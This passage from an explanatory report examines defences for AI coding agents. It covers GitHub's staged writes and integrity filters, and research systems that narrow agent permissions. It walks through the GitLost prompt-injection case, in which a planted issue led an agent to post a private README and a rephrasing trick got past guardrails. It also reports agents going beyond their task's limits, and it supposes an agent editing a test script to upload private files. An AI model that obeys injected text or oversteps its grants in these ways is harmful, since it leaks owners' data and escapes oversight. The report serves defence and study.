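A conclusion job then summarizes the run. The firewall, API proxy and gateway keep logs, so the company could later trace how the file got out. The logs can also show smaller problems, as in a workflow that checks for new software versions. There, the firewall blocked requests to `ab.chatgpt.com`, about one in 50 of all requests, according to GitHub (2026). The block was harmless, and the maintainers could decide whether to allow the domain.

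### What staging prevents

The agent reads strangers' text but has no permission to change anything on GitHub. The safe output job in step 7 makes the changes without running a model, so it can't follow instructions hidden in the comment. If the hidden paragraph had contained an instruction to overwrite the main branch of all 40 repositories, the agent would have lacked permission to do so, and the safe output job would have had no such operation.

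Staging also lets GitHub check all of an agent's proposed writes together. For example, a developer can allow at most three pull requests per run, and GitHub enforces the limit before creating any of them. However, the agent can't see the results of its writes during the run, so it can't post a comment, read the reply and adjust its next action.

The fixed checks can count comments and remove links, but they can't judge whether ordinary-looking text should be public. GitHub leaves that judgment to the detection agent, which is another probabilistic defence. This agent uses the same AI engine as the first agent unless the developer adds other scanners. It has a security-focused prompt and no write permissions. But the text it reads may include the stranger's instructions, and it sees saved files rather than the live repositories, so it may not recognize a passage as private.

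### Filtering what the agent reads

The gateway can remove untrusted material from tool results before the model sees them. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a ranking of content by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. The strictest level, `merged`, admits only merged pull requests and changes already in the main branch. The next level, `approved`, adds material from the repository's owners, members and collaborators. Below that, `unapproved` adds material from contributors, and `none` also admits material from people with no history in the repository.

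This defence looks only at the author's standing, so it doesn't have to recognize an attack, and a stranger can't get past it by repeatedly rephrasing a malicious instruction.

However, a workflow that sorts or summarizes bug reports has to read material from outsiders. GitHub Next suggests the `unapproved` level for this work, but that level still admits an attacker who has made a small, legitimate contribution. Maintainers can instead keep the stricter `approved` level and label each issue they want the agent to read. This brings back human review, but a maintainer who reads issue 12 in a browser won't see the hidden paragraph and may approve it with the rest of the issue.

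The filter also works on tool calls. If a workflow instead puts the issue's text directly into the prompt during activation, GitHub describes cleaning the text but not filtering it by author.

GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of March 18 introduced automatic minimum levels, `approved` for public repositories and `none` for private ones. At first, workflows that signed in through a GitHub App, a way for software to get its own access to repositories, were exempt from the minimum in public repositories. Version 0.62.5 closed this gap, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of March 23.

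### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma published an attack very similar to the theft in the example. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that ran when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body, could post a comment, and had read access to other repositories in the organization, including private ones.

Levi's team filed an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. It also posted a README from a public repository. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the agent tried a third repository, which had no README.

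GitHub's guardrails were supposed to prevent this. Levi tried variations of the request and found that adding the word "Additionally" led the model to rework its answer instead of refusing. The agent read a file its token gave it access to and proposed a comment its workflow allowed, so the published attack did not require escaping a container, stealing a token or getting past the firewall.

Noma sells security products for AI agents, and it demonstrated the attack on repositories its own researcher had set up. The test shows that this configuration could leak private files, not that any customer lost data. It still reveals more about the system's weaknesses than coverage such as InfoQ's *How GitHub Is Securing Agentic Workflows in Modern CI CD Systems*, which summarizes GitHub's design without testing it.

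The configuration was not the default. GitHub says its tools can read only the current repository and public ones until someone adds a token for other private repositories. The `allowed-repos` setting then permits every repository the token covers, unless the developer narrows it. Setting it to `current` would have stopped the agent from reading the private README through those tools.

Noma proposed that GitHub's documentation warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub hadn't added the warning, but Forkast reports that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, without issuing a security advisory or public statement. Forkast takes this as a sign that the architectural problem remains. GitHub's threat model counts overly permissive settings as a known way for the configuration layer to fail, but a warning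 in the documentation can't help developers who don't read it.

#### Tracking where data came from

A rule about data flow could stop the theft without anyone having to judge the comment. GitHub's integrity filter is based on decentralized information flow control, which attaches sets of tags to data and programs. One of these sets, the secrecy label, records where private data came from.

Let *S*(agent) and *S*(resource) be the secrecy labels of the agent and the resource. The agent can read a resource only if *S*(resource) ⊆ *S*(agent), and can write to it only if *S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(resource). To read the private repository `acme/payroll`, the agent needs the tag `repo:acme/payroll` in its label. A public issue has an empty secrecy label, and a label with that tag isn't a subset of the empty set. If the agent then tries to comment on the issue, the system refuses.

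The refusal would also apply to a harmless comment, because the rule depends on what the agent is allowed to read, not on what it wrote. The company would need separate workflows for private repositories and public comments.

This system recorded secrecy labels but did not yet enforce them when GitHub Next described it, so it could not prevent leaks between repositories. GitHub has since added controls. The gateway's documentation describes policies that limit where agents can write, and version 0.88.4, released in September 2026, automatically generates confidentiality policies for workflows that sign in through a GitHub App. By default, the gateway now lets workflows in public repositories read only public repositories, which should block the theft in the example unless the developer turns the limit off.

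### What still rests on trust

The containers normally share the VM's kernel, so a flaw in it could let an attacker move from the agent's container to the tokens in the others. GitHub is previewing an option that uses Cloud Hypervisor to run the agent in its own small virtual machine. Ordinary Docker containers remain the default, and GitHub plans to remove two older alternatives.

A flaw in a privileged container, such as the gateway, could be just as damaging. The gateway starts MCP servers through the Docker socket, which in effect gives it access to the whole machine. An attacker who took over the gateway could therefore probably reach every secret in the job, including the API proxy's token.

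The company also has to trust the software that builds and checks its workflows. In March 2026, GitHub removed the vulnerability scanner Trivy from the project after a supply chain compromise, in which attackers tamper with software before users receive it. The compiler's use of exact version numbers doesn't protect the company if a version is already malicious.

Finally, the output checks have to catch harmful writes that the configuration permits. An agent allowed to open pull requests can submit working code that contains a backdoor. If the detection agent misses it, the company depends on the person who reviews the change before merging it.

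## How narrowly can an agent's authority be fitted to its task?

The GitLost attack worked because the developer's token could read private repositories unrelated to the issue. A misled agent can do less harm when its access closely matches its task.

### What a grant contains

A grant is a permission that specifies an operation, the resource it applies to, any limits on the arguments, and how long it lasts. For the invented coding assistant, which only has to summarize issue 12, the token and the task compare like this:

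| Part of the grant | What the token allows | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Read and write | Read |
| Resource | 40 repositories | `acme/website` |
| Argument limits | None | Issue 12 only |
| Duration | Until the token expires or someone cancels it | Until the summary is finished |

Two operations on 40 repositories make 80 operation-resource pairs, and the task needs one of them. A read-only token would remove 40 pairs, but the assistant could still read every private file. Restricting the token to `acme/website` would remove 78 pairs, and the assistant could no longer read the private file.

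The count doesn't measure how dangerous each pair is. "Write" covers both posting a comment and overwriting the main branch. If the user wants the summary posted under the issue, the task needs a second pair but only a harmless part of it, so the grant must also limit the arguments. OAuth scopes usually lack such limits. GitHub's staged writes come closer, since a developer can allow a comment and nothing else.

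How long a permission lasts matters because an agent keeps reading new text. If a permission granted for summarizing one issue expires when the summary is done, the agent can't use it to follow an instruction hidden in the next issue.

### Why fixed roles fit agents badly

Companies usually assign permissions by role, so everyone in accounting gets the same access. This works when the work in each role is predictable, but an agent's task is given in plain language and can change with every request.

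*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue in a named repository. The user's next request may need none of the access this one requires.

Even the request may not reveal everything the agent will need. In an example from *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), an agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py`, but partway through, `src/serialization.py` turns out to need changing too. Santos-Grueiro ran 37 coding tasks five times each with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B. The agent succeeded in 21% of runs when it had only the access specified at the start. With a broad fixed allowlist, it succeeded in 97% of runs but went outside the task's limits in about 8%. A role broad enough to cover every task has the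 same problem, because it grants more access than any single task needs.

### Restricting tools by instruction or by proxy

The easiest way to narrow an agent's access is to tell the model which tools it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares this in tests with a proxy that withholds the other tools.

Uppala built a registry of 507 tools for services such as Stripe and GitHub, and gave each a category, such as payments or analytics. He then wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent from one category to use a tool from another. Some contain an explicit request for the forbidden operation, some imply it, some include a claim of special authority ("I'm the CFO"), and some start with a harmless request. In one task of this last kind, a developer agent has to merge a code change and then validate it by charging a test account. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools for each task.

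Each of three models attempted all 200 tasks under three conditions. In one, it saw the tools from both categories without any guidance. In another, it saw the same tools, along with an instruction that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest. In the last, the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list. The table shows how often the model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Instruction only | Proxy |
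|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The instruction helped every model but was far less reliable for some than for others. Claude Haiku 4.5 was most easily misled by claims of authority. Attempts that used such claims succeeded 96% of the time without guidance and 22% of the time with the instruction.

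The middle column probably overstates the risk for some models, because Uppala forced the model to call a tool every time. He also ran a version in which the model could decline, using 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the instruction to guide them, Haiku made no call in 99% of these and Qwen made none in 35%, though some of Qwen's calls may have been to permitted tools. All three models are also small, and none is among the strongest available in 2026.

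The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the tool list. Uppala's claim of less than 2 milliseconds holds for the median but not for the slowest requests. The slowest 5% took more than 2.5 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% took more than 4.4. He measured this on a single machine, so a real deployment would add network delays. Even so, the delay is tiny compared with the time a model takes to respond.

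On 140 ordinary requests, filtering raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% with the instruction to 82.1% with the proxy, but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy didn't refuse any permitted call, so Uppala attributes the differences to how each model chooses from a shorter list.

#### What the zero proves

Uppala argues that the proxy's result of zero, unlike the other figures, is a structural guarantee. He is right, because a model that must choose from a list of permitted tools can't choose a forbidden one. But the result would therefore have been zero for any model and any set of tasks, so the 200 tasks provide no evidence for the guarantee.

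Hiding a tool isn't enough by itself, because injected text could supply the tool's name. The guarantee comes from a second check, in which the proxy compares each call with the agent's role and refuses it if the two don't match. That argument needs several assumptions:

- **The policy is correct.** If someone gives a refund tool the category "analytics", the proxy will offer it to every analytics agent.
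- **The proxy can trust its inputs.** Uppala assumes that nobody has tampered with the tool registry or forged the signed token that states the agent's role.
- **The agent has no other route.** A shell with its own network connection and a copy of the key would bypass the proxy.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how the agent uses permitted tools. In the invented theft, the assistant needs `read_file` and `post_comment`, which both belong in a developer category, so the proxy would allow both calls. Its policy limits operations only by broad category, with no limits on the repository, the arguments or the duration.

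Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a filter that changes which tools an agent sees as its task proceeds. An agent summarizing an email never sees the tools for sending or deleting one. If the task involves sending an email, the tool for that appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. The defence fails if text from an email can mark the recipient as confirmed. Iyer and Suresh Babu also state that the filter doesn't stop an agent from passing bad arguments to a tool it is allowed to use.

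### Permission to use a tool, and permission for one call

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, objects that many agent frameworks check only that a tool exists in the tool list and that its arguments have the right type. A payment to `acct_ATTACKER_999` passes both checks because an attacker's account number has the same type as any other.

One researcher examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that fail. To show this, he passed LangChain a prewritten call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain executed it against a simulated payment system.

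His remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that examines each call before it runs:

1. It refuses any tool that the policy doesn't mention.
2. It refuses an argument that isn't on the operator's list for that argument, such as the merchant's own account.
3. It refuses an amount of money outside a set range.
4. It refuses a call that changes something unless the call has an identifier that prevents it from running twice.

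An error at any stage also leads to a refusal. An early version of ScopeGate refused amounts above the ceiling but let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), because a computer evaluates "NaN is greater than 100" as false. The current version requires a finite number within the range.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls made by an attacking model that learned the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten are too few to show that it would rarely refuse legitimate calls. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the tool and the tests.

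The operator has to write ScopeGate's lists without using any model output. If the model could add an account to the approved list, injected text could make it add the attacker's account.

#### Answers to the objection

The check can be seen as the application developer's responsibility, since LangChain lets developers require a person to approve calls and Stripe lets customers restrict what a key may do. Mellafe Zuvic accepts this and describes his findings as defaults that could be safer, not as vulnerabilities. He didn't examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may perform further checks. But many developers will keep the defaults, and asking a person to approve every call works poorly once people stop reading the prompts.

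His title also uses "capability" to mean an entry in a list of tools, not in Hardy's sense. A payout tool tied to the merchant's own account would give the model no way to specify the attacker's account, so the objection doesn't apply to capabilities of that kind.

A harder problem for ScopeGate is that an approved list works only when the operator knows the right values in advance. That is true of a merchant's payout account, but not of a restaurant bill the user asks the agent to pay tonight. Zheng and colleagues add that such a list ignores where a value came from. The PDF in their example contains hidden instructions for the agent to create the issue in `attacker/repo`. A list of banned sites wouldn't catch this, because the repository is on an ordinary code-hosting service. The call is wrong because the repository's name came from the PDF, when only the user should have supplied it.

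### Grants made for one task

AgentCap, PORTICO and IntentCap are research systems that issue narrow, temporary grants while the agent works. In each, a model proposes actions and fixed code decides whether to allow them.

#### AgentCap

In AgentCap, a developer writes a policy for each application. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, define a small language for these policies. A grant for the invented assistant could look like this:

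```
grant read_issue {
  action: read
  resource: "acme/website/issues"
  intent: [summarize_issue]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [repo, number]
}
```

The model states a purpose, such as `summarize_issue`, with each call it requests. A policy engine checks the request and issues a signed token that is valid for one call within the next 30 seconds. A separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. A misled model can state a false purpose, so the `intent` line only stops it from reusing a token for a different declared purpose.

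The last line of the grant does more to stop an attack, because it marks the repository and issue number as arguments that need trusted support. AgentCap records which values came from the user's request and which came from untrusted text. If the stranger's issue supplies the name of a private repository, the policy engine refuses the call unless the user also mentioned that repository.

AgentCap can also forbid combinations of permissions, so that an agent with permission to read sensitive data can't get permission to contact outsiders in the same session. Each agent has a trust score that falls after a refused request or other suspicious event. By default, the agent loses its write access after two such events and all its access after three.

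Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with 949 injection attacks. AgentCap cut the attacks' success rate from 33.2% to 0% against GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% against the older GPT-4o. In some of the remaining successes, the attacker only wanted the model to say something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. In others, the policy didn't mark an argument as needing support or a source as untrusted.

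On ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, it fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points. These are single runs, so small differences could be chance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao finalized the policies before the runs, but wrote them using descriptions of the tasks they would test. A company usually can't read its users' requests in advance.

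Progent, an earlier system, avoids that work by having a model write the policy at the time of the request. In the same tests, it completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap, because its policies often allowed only the argument values the model had anticipated.

Policies written by people contain mistakes too. A program that analyses AgentCap policies found that no agent could use `delete_customer` under one sample policy, because the tool required a permission that another rule forbade the agent to hold at the same time.

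#### PORTICO

Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, concentrates on when a grant ends. Someone writes a contract for each task. It lists the initial access, the extensions that the agent may request, the events that end each extension, and what is forbidden throughout. The timeout task proceeds like this:

1. The agent starts with access to `src/api.py`, that file's test and the command that runs the test.
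2. It requests access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract lists this as a possible extension, so PORTICO issues temporary handles for reading and editing the file.
3. The agent edits the file.
4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it cancels the handles.
5. If the agent tries to use an old handle, PORTICO refuses.

The agent can also ask to read `notes/packaging.md`, but the contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses at every stage. PORTICO changes the agent's grants only in response to trusted events, such as the result of a test it ran itself, so the model can't change them by saying it has finished part of the task.

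Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. The two performed equally well until the grant should have ended. After that, the version without cancellation allowed all ten attempts to reuse the old access, while PORTICO allowed none. As with Uppala's proxy, this result follows from the design. The comparison mainly shows that limiting access to the right files is not enough if the access is never cancelled.

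The extensions raised the success rate on the 37 coding tasks from 21% to 87%, still below the broad allowlist's 97%. In a smaller test on real code repositories, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 runs, while the version without cancellation succeeded in all 42. Some runs failed because the contract ended a grant too early and provided no way to renew it. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts take to write.

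Cancelling a grant also doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If the assistant had temporary access to a private file, the file's contents stay in the model's context after access ends, and the model can still put them in a comment.

#### IntentCap

IntentCap, the system built by Zheng and colleagues, has a model write each grant, which they call a lease, when the agent needs it. The model isn't free to invent the contents, because each field has exactly one permitted source:

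- The user's request supplies the goal, the chosen files, the destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a company's procedure for reporting bugs, supply the steps.
- The tool's schema supplies the operation and the arguments it accepts.
- Tool results supply data, such as the figures in a table.

In the PDF example, the lease allows the agent to create one issue in `org/proj` and then expires. Fixed code checks that the repository name matches the user's request, so it rejects a lease for `attacker/repo`, which the user never mentioned. The body of the issue may still contain text from the PDFs.

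The rule also prevents accidents. If the agent mistakes a table heading for the name of a repository, the lease fails for the same reason.

Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events from four benchmarks through the checker. It accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events that it should have refused, and its leases covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in another set. When they treated all four sources as equally trusted, the checker wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. The replay didn't include a live agent that has to finish a task after a refusal, or an attacker who adapts to the checker, and they leave both to future work.

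The design also needs requests that clearly mark files, destinations and approvals. If a user writes "report this in the usual place", the request contains no repository name to copy into the lease. When a user pastes a document into the chat, IntentCap can't reliably identify who wrote the text, so it doesn't let that text fill any field that grants authority.

#### How they compare

| | AgentCap | PORTICO | IntentCap |
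|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the grant | A developer, for each application | Whoever writes the contract, for each task | A model, from four separate sources |
| What checks it | A policy engine, then a gateway | A monitor between the model and its tools | Fixed code that compares each field with its source |
| When it ends | After a set time or number of calls, or when the agent's trust score falls too low | When a trusted event occurs, such as a passed test | After the permitted use, or when it expires |
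| Result on attacks | GPT-5.4: success rate fell from 33.2% to 0% | 0 of 10 late reuses allowed, against 10 of 10 without cancellation | 0 of 3,746 replayed events wrongly accepted |
| Result on ordinary tasks | GPT-5.4: 7.2 points fewer completed on AgentDojo | 87% success, against 97% with a broad allowlist | All 3,813 replayed actions covered, no live tasks |

AgentCap has the best evidence of the three that it defends working agents against attacks, because the other results come from replays or from tests of a rule that the system enforces by design. PORTICO's results give the clearest measure of the drawbacks of narrow grants. IntentCap requires the least work from a policy author, but it is the furthest from being tested in real use.

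### Tracking where data came from

Some tasks require the same access that an attacker would need to steal data. Suppose the user asks the assistant to look up a planned fix in the private roadmap and post a summary of issue 12 for customers. Even the narrowest grant must allow the assistant to read a private file and write to a public channel. Whether the message is acceptable depends on which data it contains.

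CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, is designed for this problem. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern of 2023, which divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no text from outside. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that carries out the whole task.
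2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program has to extract or summarize something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes that text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The reply becomes the value of a variable.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from others keeps track of where they came from.
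5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

If the user only wants a summary of issue 12 in the customer channel, the program might be:

```python
issue = read_issue(repo="acme/website", number=12)
summary = query_ai_assistant(f"Summarize this issue: {issue}", str)
post_message(channel="customers", text=summary)
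```

The privileged model finishes this program before any model reads the issue. The hidden paragraph can therefore distort `summary`, but it can't add a line that reads a private file. This protection holds even if the quarantined model follows the injection.

If the task also includes the roadmap, a summary that draws on it is labelled as readable only by employees. The policy for `post_message` would refuse to send that summary to customers but allow it in a staff channel. The rule GitHub Next described is coarser, because it refuses every public comment from an agent that is allowed to read private data. CaMeL can still let the same agent post a summary that draws only on the public issue.

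#### What CaMeL doesn't cover

Someone has to write the policies, and a flawed policy can allow harmful calls. An attacker can still make the summary false. If the program contains a choice, such as "if the issue is urgent, alert the manager", text in the issue can determine which branch runs.

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as "close every ticket you open". If the program for a long security investigation ends by disconnecting a computer but leaves out the required approval, CaMeL detects the omission only at the last step. CaMeLoT checks the program against such rules before it runs and returns any violation to the model, which can then repair the program.

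CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents, each running CaMeL separately, work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent and has a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. The database contained an attacker's instruction to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both handled the instruction as data. But the coordinator's message to the notification agent included the summary, which contained the instruction. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so the program it wrote also emailed the details to the outside address.

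Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool result out of the instructions. Across five models, injection attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

#### What CaMeL costs

The privileged model has to write its program without seeing any results, so it can't adjust when a search finds nothing or a document has an unexpected layout. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks.

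On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL reduced the success rate by another 3.2 points on average. These tests used no policies on where data could go, so the losses come only from keeping the planning model away from the results. Strict policies would presumably increase the losses.

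Other measurements vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The developers of SecureClaw, a competing system, ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code to do so. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces higher published figures for CaMeL with OpenAI's o4-mini, which completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of the tasks in four sets, with one successful attack in 963. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed about half the tasks in three of the sets and 1.4% of the travel tasks. CaMeL's completion rate evidently depends a great deal on how well the model can write a complete plan in advance.

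Stronger models also have less to gain from CaMeL on these benchmarks. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues without CaMeL, none of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. They warn that an attacker who adapts could succeed more often than the fixed attacks in a benchmark. A company that runs CaMeL with such a model gets fewer tasks completed, but gains a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the model reacts to new attacks.

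### One gateway or every service?

These checks can all run in a gateway that every tool call passes through. The gateway needs only one policy, which Uppala argues makes access control easier to test and audit. Databases are a precedent, since they enforce their own rules instead of relying on each application to follow them.

Michael Schwartz opposes relying on a gateway. He runs Gluu, which sells access management software, so he has a commercial interest in the question. Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* reports his argument, made at a 2026 conference, that enforcing security only at the gateway means trusting all the traffic behind it, which "zero trust" security is meant to avoid. He wants a policy engine inside every service. He also points out that permission may depend on facts unrelated to the agent, such as an agreement between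 two organizations about who may use their shared data.

ScopeGate can run inside the application, beside it or at a central gateway, though Mellafe Zuvic tested it only inside the application. He says where it runs doesn't affect security as long as every call that changes something passes through the check and the model can't influence the policy. But Schwartz doesn't expect every call to pass through the gateway.

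Where a check runs also determines what information it can use. The code-hosting service has records of which repositories are private and who may read them, and a gateway would need its own copy of those rules. But the chat service has no way to detect that the text of a message came from a private file the agent read a minute earlier on the code service. Only a component with access to both calls can apply a rule such as AgentCap's ban on combining sensitive data with outside contact.

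A company that can maintain both a gateway and a policy engine in each service should let each service decide who may use its data and have the gateway restrict combinations of services. Each engine adds its own logs and rules, and Schwartz acknowledges that people will need better tools to act on them. A company that can maintain only a gateway has to block every other route to its services.

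## How much convenience does least privilege cost?

Santos-Grueiro's agent failed most of its coding tasks when it had only the access specified at the start. Narrow permissions also slow people down, and the person who chooses a restriction often isn't the one who loses time.

| Cost | Example with the invented coding assistant | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Someone has to allow each test run | User |
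| Blocked legitimate work | The sandbox refuses a package the task needs | User |
| Configuration | Someone lists the permitted repositories, websites and tools | Developer in a small team, administrator in a company |
| Delay | The assistant asks a question at 6 p.m. and waits until morning | User |
| Debugging | An upload fails, and any of several programs could be the cause | Developer, then administrator |

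### Blocked work, setup and debugging

People, like software, can block legitimate work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the tasks. Participants who had to decide on every action refused about 6% of the required ones.

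According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier in auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. A wrong block usually leads to one retry, because the model tries another way to do the work. Fixed rules can be more disruptive. CaMeL, which uses them, reduced even the strongest models' success rate by 13 percentage points.

Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Users who write their own rules often make them very broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many had allowed any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

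Debugging gets harder as more programs handle each request. Suppose the assistant can't upload its changes to the code-hosting service. The network rules may omit the service's address, Git may reject the proxy's certificate, or the proxy may hold an expired or read-only token. The evidence may be spread across several logs, some of which only an administrator can open. The assistant may also have tried workarounds, so the error the developer sees may not be the original one.

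The software adds little delay. Uppala's proxy took milliseconds, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a small possible effect on speed and token use. Waiting for a person to approve an action takes much longer. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, though early adopters may have been more productive anyway.

### What the approval figures show

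Anthropic has reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts around the time it launched auto mode in March 2026, and 97% in August. Neither figure measures how many prompts users read.

Careful reviewers could produce the same figures, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of prompts if 2% were for harmful actions. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they read some dialogs. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as wanting a different design, so the gap doesn't measure how closely they read prompts.

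Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because each tester saw one command they should have refused. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if repetition wears down attention. However, Anthropic doesn't report randomizing the number of prompts, so the testers who got past 50 may have been the fastest clickers. The testers also weren't working on their own code, which gave them less reason to be careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them. And Anthropic published the study to justify replacing prompts with its classifier.

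Frequent prompts could have this effect because nearly all of them are for harmless actions. Reading one closely rarely changes the answer, and approving it is the quickest way to get back to work. The text of a prompt also may not show whether the action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

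Developers describe the same habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are volunteers' descriptions of themselves, so developers are probably less careful than the figures suggest. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

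Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as preferences. A system that learned from a tired user's clicks would infer that the user wanted to allow everything.

#### Fewer prompts may not be enough

Yan compared three ways of making permission decisions:

| | User decides every action | Model allows some, user decides the rest | User writes four rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
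| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who saw only ten prompts approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% for those who saw all 18. Removing eight prompts did not appear to make people more careful, which suggests that the number of prompts was not the main problem. However, the session was too short to show what happens after hundreds of prompts.

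The people who wrote rules did worst. For each type of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, but when prompted about actions they hadn't requested, they approved two-thirds of them. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only statistically reliable difference was between them and the group that decided every action. Yan can't explain why they approved so many. The study was also a simulation, with no real money or data at risk.

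Yan's participants still refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions instead of commands, and more than a third of the actions they saw should have been refused. Permission prompts may work reasonably well when they are readable and often matter, which is rarely true of a coding agent's prompts.

### Four approval policies on one task

Suppose the user asks the invented assistant to fix the missing login button described in issue 12 and upload the result. The assistant takes 30 actions, all of them harmless:

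- 12 reads or searches of project files
- 8 edits to project files
- 6 runs of the tests, with `npm test`
- 1 deletion of an old build folder inside the project
- 1 package installation
- 1 download of a documentation page, with `curl`
- 1 upload of the finished branch

An interruption is any point where the assistant has to wait for the user. The counts below follow from the assumptions in the table and aren't measurements.

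| Policy | Assumption | Interruptions | Error it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Reads need no approval | 18 | The user approves a harmful command without reading it |
| Allow for the session | The user approves each kind of action once | 6 | A later action differs from the one the user had in mind |
| Allow freely inside a sandbox | The project is writable, and the list of allowed websites starts empty | 3 | The assistant does damage inside the boundary, such as deleting work the user hasn't saved to Git |
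| Let a classifier decide | The classifier works like the one in Claude Code | 0 | The classifier mistakes a harmful action for one the user wanted |

If the first policy also covered reads, it would interrupt the user 30 times.

#### Allow for the session

The user's six approvals cover edits, tests, deletion, installation, downloads and uploads. Once the user has approved `npm test`, the assistant can edit the test script to upload private files and run the tests again without another prompt. A safer approval would cover only the exact command and lapse if the script changed, but it would bring back some of the prompts.

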